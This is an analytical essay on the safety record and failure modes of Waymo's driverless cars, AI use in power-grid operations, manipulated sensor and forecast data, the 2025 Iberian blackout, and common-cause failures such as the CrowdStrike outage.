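The company therefore assessed its own safety record, but it published the methods in peer-reviewed journals and posted the data for others to check. In its June update, Waymo (2026) quoted Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan's transport research institute, who said that the consistency across cities supports the conclusions. Insurance claims also support them. In a study of 25 million miles by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, the cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general, and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

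### What the benchmark leaves out

The human average includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and people looking at their phones. A sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. The Swiss Re comparison accounts for the age of the cars but not the state of the drivers. The benchmark also doesn't account for the time of day, and none of the five areas gets much snow.

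A few missing police reports could change the serious-injury figure. Waymo classifies a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%, which is still very large.

Two omissions matter more. The comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to judge, so the 95% figure does not show how safe the cars are on freeways. The method also counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car. If a car blocks a junction, as many did during a San Francisco blackout, or drives past a stopped school bus, it adds nothing to the total unless a collision follows.

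### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars began to stop for these buses and then set off too early. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included a feature to keep the cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' movements. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road.

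This was an error rather than a malfunction, because nothing had broken down. The feature had caused no known harm around school buses until engineers changed a different part of the software.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The Robot Report describes the Austin school district's own count of 19 passes, five of them after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company considered its fixes sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school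 districts.

On 12 January 2026, two months after the fix, another Waymo car passed a bus in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, reports that the empty car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The software fix could not have prevented this, because the wrong answer came from the person acting as the fallback. Five human drivers also passed the bus, one of them behind the Waymo car, so the car did no worse than the traffic around it.

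In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the 2025 fix had worked. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that, according to the agency, most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished the update. Neither the query nor this count shows that the fix failed. The period before the update was short and the fleet has grown, so most incidents could come after the update even if the rate fell. Suppose the cars drove 16 million miles with the fault and 100 million after the fix, and that 60 of 100 incidents came afterwards. The rate would have fallen by 76%, from 2.5 incidents per million miles to 0.6, and the fix would have helped a good deal without solving the problem. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no school-bus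 citations since March 2026.

### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway failures came in clusters. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one entry into a closed work zone in Phoenix on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April. In each case, the car drove past ramp closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put mitigations in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the work zone, given too much weight to avoiding another hazard, or done both.

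Waymo suspended freeway service again and began installing new software on 16 June. The update improved recognition of work zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Freeway rides resumed from 25 June.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo issued an update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones. Also on 6 November, a Waymo car tried to overtake highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic near San Francisco.

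California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 19 November it filed two recalls, one for closed lanes and one for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo had already fixed the police-direction problem with software, but it had no final remedy for the closed-lane problem, so it kept the cars off freeways.

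Press reports give very different numbers of recalled vehicles, mainly because they describe different filings.

| Action | Problem | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, December 2025 | School buses | 3,067 |
| Recall, May 2026 | Flooded roads | 3,791 |
| Recall, July 2026 | Freeway work zones | 3,871 |
| Query, November 2026 | Whether the school-bus fix worked | 2,895 |
| Two recalls, November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes; police hand signals | 4,488 each |

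Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in July because its cars were known to have entered work zones 13 times. The recall total includes every car with the affected software, even those that never malfunctioned, so it shows how many cars had the fault, not how often it occurred.

### The long tail

Engineers use "the long tail" for situations that are individually rare but so numerous that a car keeps encountering them. One example is a flooded road. According to NHTSA, the software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on a higher-speed road. Other examples are a police officer waving traffic through a red light and a line of cones with a gap wide enough for a car.

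Some invented numbers show why even a fleet with long experience keeps meeting unfamiliar situations. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd situation, and a car meets each kind once in 100 million miles on average. After 271 million miles, a fleet would have met most of them several times, but would not yet have met about 660. At 4 million miles a week, it would then meet roughly 27 of these unfamiliar situations every week. The real problem is probably worse, since some situations are far rarer than others and new ones keep appearing.

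Waymo responds that its cars regularly face hard situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, and could not have such a low crash rate if they handled them badly. This is a good argument for situations that are common across a fleet, but it is weaker for rare ones, because cars could mishandle those every time and barely change the average crash rate.

A driverless car can handle most unfamiliar situations by slowing down or stopping, and the low injury rate suggests that it usually does. Problems arise when the software mistakes an unusual scene for an ordinary one.

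An update may not prevent the next failure because updates tend to fix one cause, and the same failure can have several. A car can pass a school bus because its software misjudges who is in the way or because a remote worker gives it a wrong answer, and fixing the software does not prevent the worker's mistake. Similarly, a car that has learned to obey a ramp-closure sign may still misread a gap between cones. Waymo has not published enough about the October and November incidents to show whether the June update missed a new kind of closure or failed on a familiar one.

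These cases support the argument's second premise, that AI fails in ways ordinary testing misses. The faults reached the public even though Waymo tests its software in simulation, on closed courses and in phases on public roads, and has far more driving data than most developers of safety-critical AI could collect. However, the company found the cause of the school-bus error within weeks and updated the whole fleet in 13 days. There is no comparable way to correct human drivers, including those who passed the bus in Austin.

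### What 271 million miles can prove

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so they take more driving to measure. The calculation is the one that called for three billion clean trials to confirm a one-in-a-billion failure rate, with miles in place of trials. If crashes happen independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the highest plausible rate after *n* clean miles is the one that gives such a record only a 5% chance:

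e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *r* = 2.996/*n*, or about 3/*n*

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this rule to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). At the time, about 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars, running day and night at 25 miles an hour, would have needed more than 12 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test driving alone before selling them.

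Waymo has now driven almost exactly that far, and at more than 4 million miles a week it could cover the same distance again in about 16 months. But the rule requires a record with no deaths, and Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes. It says it has not driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison. The number of fatal crashes cannot be higher than its count of serious crashes, which is about three.

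| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Highest plausible rate per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 2.86 |

Even with no fatal crashes, Waymo would only just match the 2016 yardstick, and a single fatal crash would put the upper limit well above it. In that case, deaths alone could not yet show whether the cars were deadlier than people. The yardstick is also rough, because it counts deaths instead of crashes and includes freeways and country roads.

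Estimating a death rate takes far more driving than ruling out a high one. If a fleet were as deadly as human drivers, estimating its death rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths, which would mean 8.8 billion miles of driving. At 4 million miles a week, that would take 42 years.

There is indirect evidence that the cars prevent deaths. They don't speed, they remove the risk of drunk driving, and serious injuries have fallen so much that it would be surprising if deaths hadn't fallen too. Waymo also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran these simulations itself, so they are weaker evidence than its road record.

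The rule also works only if the driver stays the same, but Waymo keeps changing the software. According to NHTSA, the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week in October 2025. The release with the school-bus fault was therefore in wide use for roughly 15 million miles before Waymo began to replace it. Having no deaths over that distance would rule out only a death rate above 20 per 100 million miles, which is 18 times the human rate. Having no serious injuries would barely show that the release was no worse than an average driver, and by then the release would be out of date.

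Pooling the releases, as Waymo does, gives a reliable average for the past. Applying that average to the next release means assuming it will resemble the earlier ones. Releases usually do, or the record would be less consistent, but the August 2025 release shows that an update can make one behaviour worse.

In Atlanta, a new city for Waymo, its cars had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles. Waymo lists this as a 100% reduction, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and a fleet exactly as dangerous as they are would have none about 15% of the time. Less severe crashes are more informative because there are more of them. Injury crashes in Atlanta were 87% below the human benchmark, which is strong evidence that the benefit on surface streets carried over to the city.

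The most doubtful assumption is that failures are independent. Five cars entered work zones in Phoenix on one day, and seven did so around San Francisco on another. When every car has the same software, they are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure. Ten million miles driven past the same few closures therefore provide less evidence than the mileage suggests, and a single new road layout can cause several failures before anyone reacts.

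### Does delay cost lives?

Waymo defends early deployment by citing a RAND study that compared deploying driverless cars when they were only slightly safer than people with waiting years for much safer ones. Starting early avoided more harm, because people went on crashing during the wait. Waymo's record makes this argument stronger for city streets than it was in the study, since its cars are already far better than the average driver.

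In June 2026, Waymo estimated that its fleet, at its size then, would avoid one serious crash every eight days and 13 injury crashes a week. By that estimate, if regulators had taken every Waymo car off the road for three months and average human drivers had covered the same miles, there would have been about 11 more serious crashes and 170 more injury crashes. Robotaxis may add some trips that people would not otherwise have made, but total injury crashes would rise only if Waymo drove more than five miles for every human mile it replaced.

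However, no regulator proposed that. California banned the cars from freeways but left them on surface streets, the only place where a benefit has been measured. The ban may do some harm, because some passengers will have taken the freeway with a human driver instead, but the 95% figure cannot be used to estimate that harm.

The Texas request was also narrow, covering only school-run hours. Each million miles that Waymo drives in Austin in place of an average person avoids about 0.17 serious crashes, so a suspension that removed 200,000 miles of driving would have led to about 0.03 additional serious crashes. A suspension that also prevented ten illegal passes would have been worthwhile if each pass had more than about a 0.3% chance of seriously injuring a child. Nobody knows the real chance. Nineteen passes without a collision are compatible with anything up to about 15%, though it was probably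 lower because the cars' sensors were still working and their record with pedestrians is good. Because the suspension would have led to so few additional crashes, refusing the request is hard to justify by lives saved.

The relevant comparison for a car with a known defect is the same car after a repair or under a restriction. A surgeon with excellent results still has to stop using a contaminated instrument. Waymo seems to accept this, since its safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses and still decided on a recall. The company also treats being safer than people and being safe enough as separate claims, and bases the second on a review before each release.

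Driverless cars will always meet some rare situations they handle badly, so grounding a fleet for any known defect would keep them off the road permanently, and more people would be hurt. A restriction makes sense when it prevents more expected harm than it causes. This favours narrow restrictions that officials can impose quickly and lift when the evidence improves.

California's regulator wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to work zones and emergency vehicles before it lets them back on freeways. Total mileage would be weak evidence, because most freeway miles contain no closure. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a car enters fewer than one in 1,000 of the closed lanes it encounters would take about 3,000 closures without a mistake. Those closures would also have to vary enough that the cars weren't just repeating the same situation.

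## What could AI errors do to a power grid?

A driverless car that can't interpret a scene can usually slow down or stop, but a power grid has to keep running. Grids store little electricity compared with what customers use, so generators and batteries must match demand almost exactly, every second. Operators already use AI to help with this balancing, mostly for forecasts, and laboratories are testing AI to advise them in emergencies.

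### How operators keep supply and demand equal

Operators can use the grid's frequency, the number of cycles its alternating current completes each second, to tell whether supply matches demand. It should be 60 in North America and 50 in Europe. Most large power stations generate electricity with heavy rotors that spin in step with the grid. When customers take more power than the stations supply, the extra energy comes from the spinning rotors, which slow down, and the frequency falls. It rises when customers take less.

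Operators balance supply and demand in stages. The day before, they forecast each hour's demand and the output of wind and solar farms, then schedule enough other power stations to cover the difference. During the day they update the forecast and adjust the stations' output every few minutes. Between those adjustments, automatic controls respond to changes in frequency within seconds.

Forecasts are never exactly right, and a power station can break down at any moment. Operators therefore pay for reserves, which are generators, batteries or customers that can raise output or cut consumption at short notice.

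An imbalance can become a blackout once the reserves run out. Operators first cut off some customers, usually in rotation, to protect the rest. If the frequency falls too fast for people to act, automatic relays disconnect whole blocks of customers. If it keeps falling, power stations disconnect themselves to avoid damage. Each disconnection worsens the shortage, so more stations disconnect until the grid shuts down. Restarting it can take many hours, because most power stations need outside electricity to start.

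### How much forecast error a grid can absorb

Suppose grid operators expect demand of 50 gigawatts (GW) at six in the evening and have scheduled that much supply, plus 1.5 GW of reserve. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

| Actual demand | Breakdown | Extra power needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.5 GW (1% above forecast) | None | 0.5 GW | 1 GW of reserve left |
| 51 GW (2% above) | None | 1 GW | 0.5 GW of reserve left |
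| 51 GW (2% above) | A 1 GW power station | 2 GW | 0.5 GW short |
| 52 GW (4% above) | None | 2 GW | 0.5 GW short |

A 2% error causes no outage on its own, but it uses up two-thirds of the reserve, so a breakdown that the grid would normally survive leaves it short of power. In the last two rows, operators would have to cut off about 1% of demand. A national blackout would take further failures, such as operators acting too late.

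Operators also have time to correct many errors. If demand is above the forecast made the day before by mid-morning, they have hours to start more power stations before the evening peak. The dangerous errors are those that leave operators less time than a power station needs to start.

A model's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the risk of an outage. Suppose one model underestimates demand by 1.5% every day, while another underestimates it by 0.8% on 364 days of the year and by 5% on the remaining day. The second model's average error is 0.81%, about half that of the first. Yet the first never uses more than 0.75 GW of the reserve, while the second leaves the grid 1 GW short on its bad day. The bad day is likely to be one of extreme weather, because the model's training data will contain few examples of it, and power stations are also most likely to break down in extreme weather.

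In February 2021, electricity demand in Texas peaked at 69 GW, above the 67 GW planned for an extreme winter and the 57 GW peak of a typical one, according to Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a presentation from the US government's National Laboratory of the Rockies. AI did not cause the power shortage that month. Many power stations and gas supplies failed in the cold, so Texas would have run short even with a perfect demand forecast. But demand exceeded the planned extreme by 3%, the same proportion as the hypothetical grid's entire reserve, and a model trained on earlier Texas winters would have had few comparable days to learn from.

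ERCOT, which runs the grid for about 90% of Texas's demand, now allows for this problem in some of its forecasts. According to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), its tools for predicting battery charge and the demand of large flexible customers average the results of seven models. They also use a separate deep-learning model for some extreme weather.

Demand is also changing. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a report from Idaho National Laboratory, points out that a data centre's consumption depends on what its users and AI systems are computing, not on the weather or the time of day. Past demand is therefore a poorer guide to future demand, which is distribution shift across a whole grid. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, forecasts that US data-centre demand will grow from 4 GW to 84 GW by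 2030.

Machine learning now often forecasts better than traditional statistics, so the risk of errors doesn't mean that operators should go back to older methods. Stewart and colleagues cite a study in which combining machine learning with live sensor data cut imbalances by up to 30%. A fair comparison of the old and new methods would cover the worst days as well as the average ones.

### What AI does in control rooms

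Most grid operators use AI for work that leaves time to correct a mistake. In an International Energy Agency survey that CSIS describes, 70% of operators said they used it for managing equipment and planning, but only 23% used it in daily operations such as forecasting demand. They were sceptical about relying on it for critical decisions and preferred to use it for advice.

| Task | Example | Stage in 2025 or early 2026 |
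|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Battery charge and large flexible demand in Texas | In use |
| Maintenance | Finding transformers close to failure in Louisiana | In use |
| Checking market data | Finding the causes of odd prices in Texas | In development |
| Sorting outage reports | An assistant for California's grid operator | Pilot |
| Alarm triage | EPRI's aLLarMa | Open for testing |
| Advice in emergencies | The National Laboratory of the Rockies' eGridGPT | Prototype |

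Some of the pilots may have entered service since. The utility Entergy's system in Louisiana can already reroute power automatically. It also uses data from smart meters to predict which transformers will fail, so that crews can replace them first. Stewart and colleagues report that it has prevented 536 outages. That figure is hard to check, because some of the replaced transformers might have lasted. The likely harm from an error is limited. A false alarm wastes a working transformer, and a missed failure leaves a neighbourhood without power, as it would have been without the AI.

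Errors in alarm triage could do more damage. Equipment across a grid sends alarms to the control room, and Kroposki gives 1,000 an hour as an example of a flood, which would leave an operator 3.6 seconds to read each one. An AI assistant could group the alarms and pick out the urgent ones, but an operator who needs the summary has no time to check it against the full list. If the summary leaves out the alarm that matters, the operator may never see it. Hospital staff, by contrast, know that most sepsis alerts are false and can examine the patient.

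*View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026), from EPRI, a research institute that works with electricity companies, describes aLLarMa, a tool that answers plain-English questions about alarms. EPRI keeps the grid's data separate from the language model and says this eliminates hallucinations, which are statements the model makes up. Even if it does, the tool could misread a question and retrieve the wrong alarms. EPRI's assistants for planning and simulation are at an earlier stage, and some are still experiments.

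Operators most need help during emergencies, according to Kroposki, which is also when they have the least time to question advice. The laboratory's eGridGPT combines a language model with simulations of the grid. In a demonstration, a related alarm tool proposes steps such as changing the output of power stations, and the operator answers yes or no to each. This keeps a person involved in the decision, provided the operator has time to think before answering. ERCOT lists similar advice, including when to cut off customers' power, only as a possible future use.

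Several things slow the adoption of AI in large control rooms. North American security standards restrict the use of cloud computing, where much modern AI runs. ERCOT adds that its own data is often incomplete or inconsistent, that few of its staff have experience with machine learning, and that experts hesitate to trust recommendations they can't explain. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that adoption will be slow where errors have serious consequences.

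Smaller utilities may adopt AI faster. Stewart and colleagues note that these utilities face lighter regulation and tend to buy finished products, often without the bargaining power to have them changed. In the US, no widespread regulation covers AI in the electricity sector. Manufacturers are also putting AI into equipment outside the control room. Itron, for example, is adding AI processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices. An error in one device would do little harm, but a faulty update sent to all of them could shift demand or voltage in many places at once.

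For now, operators could lose most of these tools and carry on, so grids depend on AI less than its spread suggests. That could change as grids become more complicated. Stewart and colleagues warn that reliance on AI could leave operators, who are the fallback if it fails, without an understanding of the system they run.

### How false readings can pass a consistency check

Control room operators need to know what the grid is doing to make decisions, but meters fail and their readings never agree exactly. Operators therefore use state estimation, which calculates the flows and voltages that best fit all the readings, given the laws of physics. The grid has more meters than this calculation needs, so operators can check the readings against one another.

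Suppose 100 megawatts (MW) enter a substation on one line and leave on two others, 60 MW to the north and 40 MW to the south. The incoming line has one meter, and each outgoing line has a meter at each end. If no power is lost, the incoming flow must equal the two outgoing flows combined, and the two meters on each outgoing line must show the same flow.

| | Correct readings | One faulty meter | Consistent false readings |
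|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming line | 100 | 100 | 115 |
| North line, near end | 60 | 75 | 75 |
| North line, far end | 60 | 60 | 75 |
| South line, near end | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| South line, far end | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Estimated flow north | 60 | 65.6 | 75 |
| Estimated flow south | 40 | 38.1 | 40 |
| Total squared mismatch | 0 | 141 | 0 |

The calculation looks for the northern flow *n* and the southern flow *s* that make the total squared mismatch as small as possible. With one faulty meter, that total is

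(*n* + *s* − 100)² + (*n* − 75)² + (*n* − 60)² + 2(*s* − 40)²

No values of *n* and *s* bring the total down to zero. The best fit leaves 141, which is a sign that something is wrong. The largest mismatch, 9.4 MW, is at the near end of the north line. If the software discards that reading and repeats the calculation, the other four readings fit 60 and 40 exactly.

The false readings in the last column also agree perfectly, so the check finds no error. It compares the readings with one another and with the laws of physics, and a northern flow of 75 MW would be physically possible. If the line's limit were 70 MW, operators might reroute power to relieve an overload that didn't exist. False readings that were too low could hide a real overload.

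This can happen without an attacker. If a software fault raised every reading by 10%, the meters would show 110, 66, 66, 44 and 44, which are also consistent. Adding more meters would not help if the same fault affected them too. One trustworthy meter outside the faulty system would expose the error, as would a figure from the power station that supplied the electricity.

Deliberate manipulation is harder in practice than the example suggests. Three of the five readings had to be wrong by matching amounts, and a real grid has far more meters and other sources of information. Engineers are also developing detectors that learn normal patterns and compare current readings with them. A detector might flag 75 MW as unusual for a mild Tuesday night, but it might also reject correct readings during a once-in-a-decade storm, when operators need them most.

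### Experiments with manipulated forecasts

Forecasting models often use weather data from outside companies, so an attacker might be able to alter the models' inputs without breaking into the control room. Researchers have used adversarial examples in simulations to test the possible effects.

In *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025) simulated the period after a blackout, when operators reconnect customers in stages and use forecasts to decide how many to add at once. They tested a modified version of a standard local network with 123 connection points, divided into four small grids that restart separately. They assumed that an attacker could change the weather data and query the forecasting model, but could not see how the model worked.

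One of the small grids restarted normally. The restoration plans for the others failed, leaving 1%, 22% and 81% of their demand without power. The worst-hit grid failed when demand was 2,844 kilowatts instead of the 2,822 in the manipulated forecast, a difference of less than 1%. An ordinary forecast error could easily be that large, so the plan might have failed without an attack. That grid was vulnerable because its generators could raise their output only slowly, and the plan left them almost no margin.

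"Failed" here means only that the researchers found no way, in their calculation, to carry out that stage of the plan within the network's limits. A real crew might reconnect fewer customers and try again, which would delay recovery but not necessarily prevent it. Chao and colleagues recommend keeping more flexible generation in reserve for the later stages. This would help against accidental errors as well as attacks, and it doesn't require a better model.

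The effect was much smaller in a study of factories that save money by shifting production to times when electricity is cheap. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, trained a model to forecast German electricity prices and then manipulated its inputs. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the model but kept the changes small enough to be hard for a person to notice. The factories still kept about 90% of their usual savings.

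The direction of the errors mattered as well as their size. A forecast that is too high all day barely affects a factory's schedule, because the cheapest hours stay the same. A smaller error that makes an expensive hour look cheap can cost the factory more. But Kortmann and Cramer measured only the factories' finances. If many factories followed the same false forecast, they might all raise consumption in the same hour, and the grid would have to cover the difference from its reserves.

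Neither simulation can show how likely an attack is, because both assume the attacker already has access to the model's inputs. In reality, someone would have to gain that access, want to use it this way and avoid detection, and the operators would have to act on the result. The experiments are more useful for finding where a small error does the most harm, such as in a small grid restarting with little spare capacity.

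### Has AI caused a blackout?

On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power in Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years. *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents the blackout as an AI failure. It says that AI systems for forecasting and stability support, which it doesn't name, gave no early warning and became "effectively unresponsive" when they were most needed.

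A panel of 49 experts, most of them from grid operators and regulators across Europe, conducted the official investigation of the blackout for ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. Neither the panel's briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), nor ENTSO-E's accompanying announcement (2026) lists AI among the causes or mentions an AI system that failed to give a warning.

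The problem was excessive voltage, not a shortage of power. Voltage is roughly the electrical pressure on a line. It tends to rise when lines are lightly loaded, and operators can lower it with equipment that absorbs reactive power. That morning the Spanish grid had begun to oscillate. Operators calmed the oscillations with measures that also raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range.

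Three groups of generators, supplying about 2 GW in total, disconnected between 12:32:57 and 12:33:17. Some generators had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them pushed the voltage higher and caused more generators to disconnect. Automatic systems in Spain and Portugal cut off customers, which is the usual remedy for a falling frequency, but this could not stop a collapse driven by high voltage. By 12:33:21 Spain had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

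ENTSO-E found no single root cause of the blackout. Spain allowed voltages of up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, so voltage could rise only slightly further before generators disconnected. Many wind and solar farms ran in a mode that did not respond to voltage, and some conventional power stations provided less support than the rules required. Operators had to switch on the equipment that lowers voltage by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of it was connected, and they had no time to connect the rest.

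The blackout is therefore better evidence of the need for faster automatic voltage control than of the dangers of AI. Such control does not need a learned model, and ENTSO-E says its recommended solutions are already technically available. For a grid with these weaknesses, fixing them would probably prevent more harm than spending the same money on AI robustness.

The Iberian case doesn't support the claim that AI has already caused, or failed to prevent, a national blackout. But one investigation can't rule out that AI has contributed to an outage elsewhere. A poor forecast could be one of many causes and go unnoticed, particularly in a small outage that nobody investigates closely.

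The technology research company Gartner has predicted that AI will cause a national shutdown by 2028. It has published no method, so the prediction should be treated as an opinion. Nobody can check how likely Gartner thinks the event is or what would count as AI having caused it. If a future blackout had as many causes as the Iberian one, and a bad AI forecast was among them, Gartner and its critics could disagree about whether the prediction had come true. The timing also looks early because, as long as operators treat most AI output as advice, a serious error has to get past them, the reserves and the automatic protection before it can shut down a country.

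The idea is plausible. Unsuitable settings on ordinary equipment helped black out two countries in under a minute, and an AI controller with a bad setting could do similar damage if it ran at hundreds of sites. This is a good reason to test automatic controllers carefully and introduce them a few sites at a time, but it doesn't make a shutdown by 2028 likely.

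## How does one fault become a widespread outage?

If hundreds of sites have the same faulty controller, they can fail together even though no site affects another. This is a common-cause failure, in which several units fail at once because they share a component, a supplier or a weakness. In a cascade, one unit fails first and brings down others that rely on it or have to take over its work. The Iberian blackout was largely a cascade, because each group of generators that disconnected pushed up the voltage for the rest. The Waymo cars that entered closed work zones in Phoenix on the same day probably failed from a common cause, because they all ran the same software.

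Cascades and common-cause failures need different remedies. Spare capacity can stop a cascade, but it won't help in a common-cause failure if the spare units have the same fault. Buying from several suppliers makes a shared fault less likely, but a cascade can still spread between different makes of equipment.

### Ten hospitals and one model

Suppose ten hospitals use AI to manage emergency admissions, and each hospital's system has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. A hospital whose system fails turns away 100 patients that day, while each hospital with a working system can take 20 extra patients.

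If the systems are independent, at least one fails on about 35 days a year. This rarely matters, because the other nine hospitals can take up to 180 extra patients. When two fail on the same day, which happens about 1.5 times a year, 200 patients need places and the other eight hospitals have only 160. The chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 100 billion billion.

Now suppose the hospitals share one model that fails for all of them at once. Each hospital still loses between three and four days a year, but they all lose the same days, and on those days 1,000 patients have nowhere to go.

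Most real systems fall between these extremes. Engineers describe where a system falls with the beta factor, β, the share of a unit's failures in which all the units fail at once. They developed it in the 1970s for nuclear power stations, where a backup pump is of little use if it has the same flaw as the main one. If each unit fails with probability *p*, all of them fail together with probability β*p*, and each fails on its own with probability (1 − β)*p*.

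| β | Days a year with at least one hospital down | All ten down together | Patients a year with nowhere to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | Practically never | About 70 |
| 1% | 35 | Once in 27 years | About 100 |
| 10% | 32 | Once in 2.7 years | About 420 |
| 100% | 4 | Once in 100 days | About 3,650 |

The average hospital fails equally often in every row. A manager who looked only at one hospital's record would see no difference between the rows, and a regulator who counted the days when at least one hospital failed would think the last row was the safest.

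Even a small β also makes backups much less effective. If a system and its backup each fail 1% of the time, and they fail independently, the chance that both are down is 0.01%. If β is 10%, meaning that 10% of failures hit both systems at once, the chance is about 0.11%, or 11 times as high.

Engineers can estimate β for pumps and valves from long records of past failures, and they often use values of up to about 10%. Nobody has comparable records for AI in essential services. The right value would also depend on the kind of failure. If the hospitals' shared model runs on one supplier's servers, a breakdown there affects all ten, but if the model misreads a rare kind of patient, the error affects only a hospital treating such a patient that day. The beta factor is also a simplification because it covers the failure of one unit or all of them, but not four out of ten.

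### The CrowdStrike update

The clearest recent example of a common-cause failure is the CrowdStrike crash of 19 July 2024, which did not involve an AI error. CrowdStrike, an American company, sells security software that runs deep inside Windows to watch for attacks. That day it sent out a small update describing what to look for. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the update required the software to check 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing input. Earlier tests missed the mismatch because they accepted any value for the last input.

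Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest American companies. The common-cause failure set off a cascade at Delta Air Lines, which cancelled about 7,000 flights over several days, partly because its crew-scheduling system could not catch up with the disruption.

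CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not stay on long enough to download the fix, so technicians had to repair them by hand. If the company had sent the update to 1% of those computers first and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike later adopted staged releases.

Releasing updates in stages works well against crashes because people notice them at once. It would work less well against a learned model that started to miss one kind of patient, because the model would keep running and its output would look normal. The first hospitals to receive it would have to compare its output with what happened to their patients, which can take months.

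### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut off power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo designs its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the cars sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation before they cross. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Waymo says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the blackout caused a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests, which delayed the replies. Cars stood at junctions with their hazard lights on and added to the congestion. Waymo halted the service and resumed it a day later.

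The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled. People had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times, and the city's emergency crews handled at least two of these retrievals. At least three cars obstructed emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

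The figure of 1,500 may count some cars more than once, because Waymo's whole fleet was only a little over 2,500 cars, spread over five metropolitan areas. If every stall was a failed attempt to cross a dark signal, about one attempt in six failed. The 7,000 successful crossings show that the cars could usually handle a dark signal, but they are little evidence of how the fleet would cope with hundreds at once, because each car that waited for an answer could also block the cars behind it.

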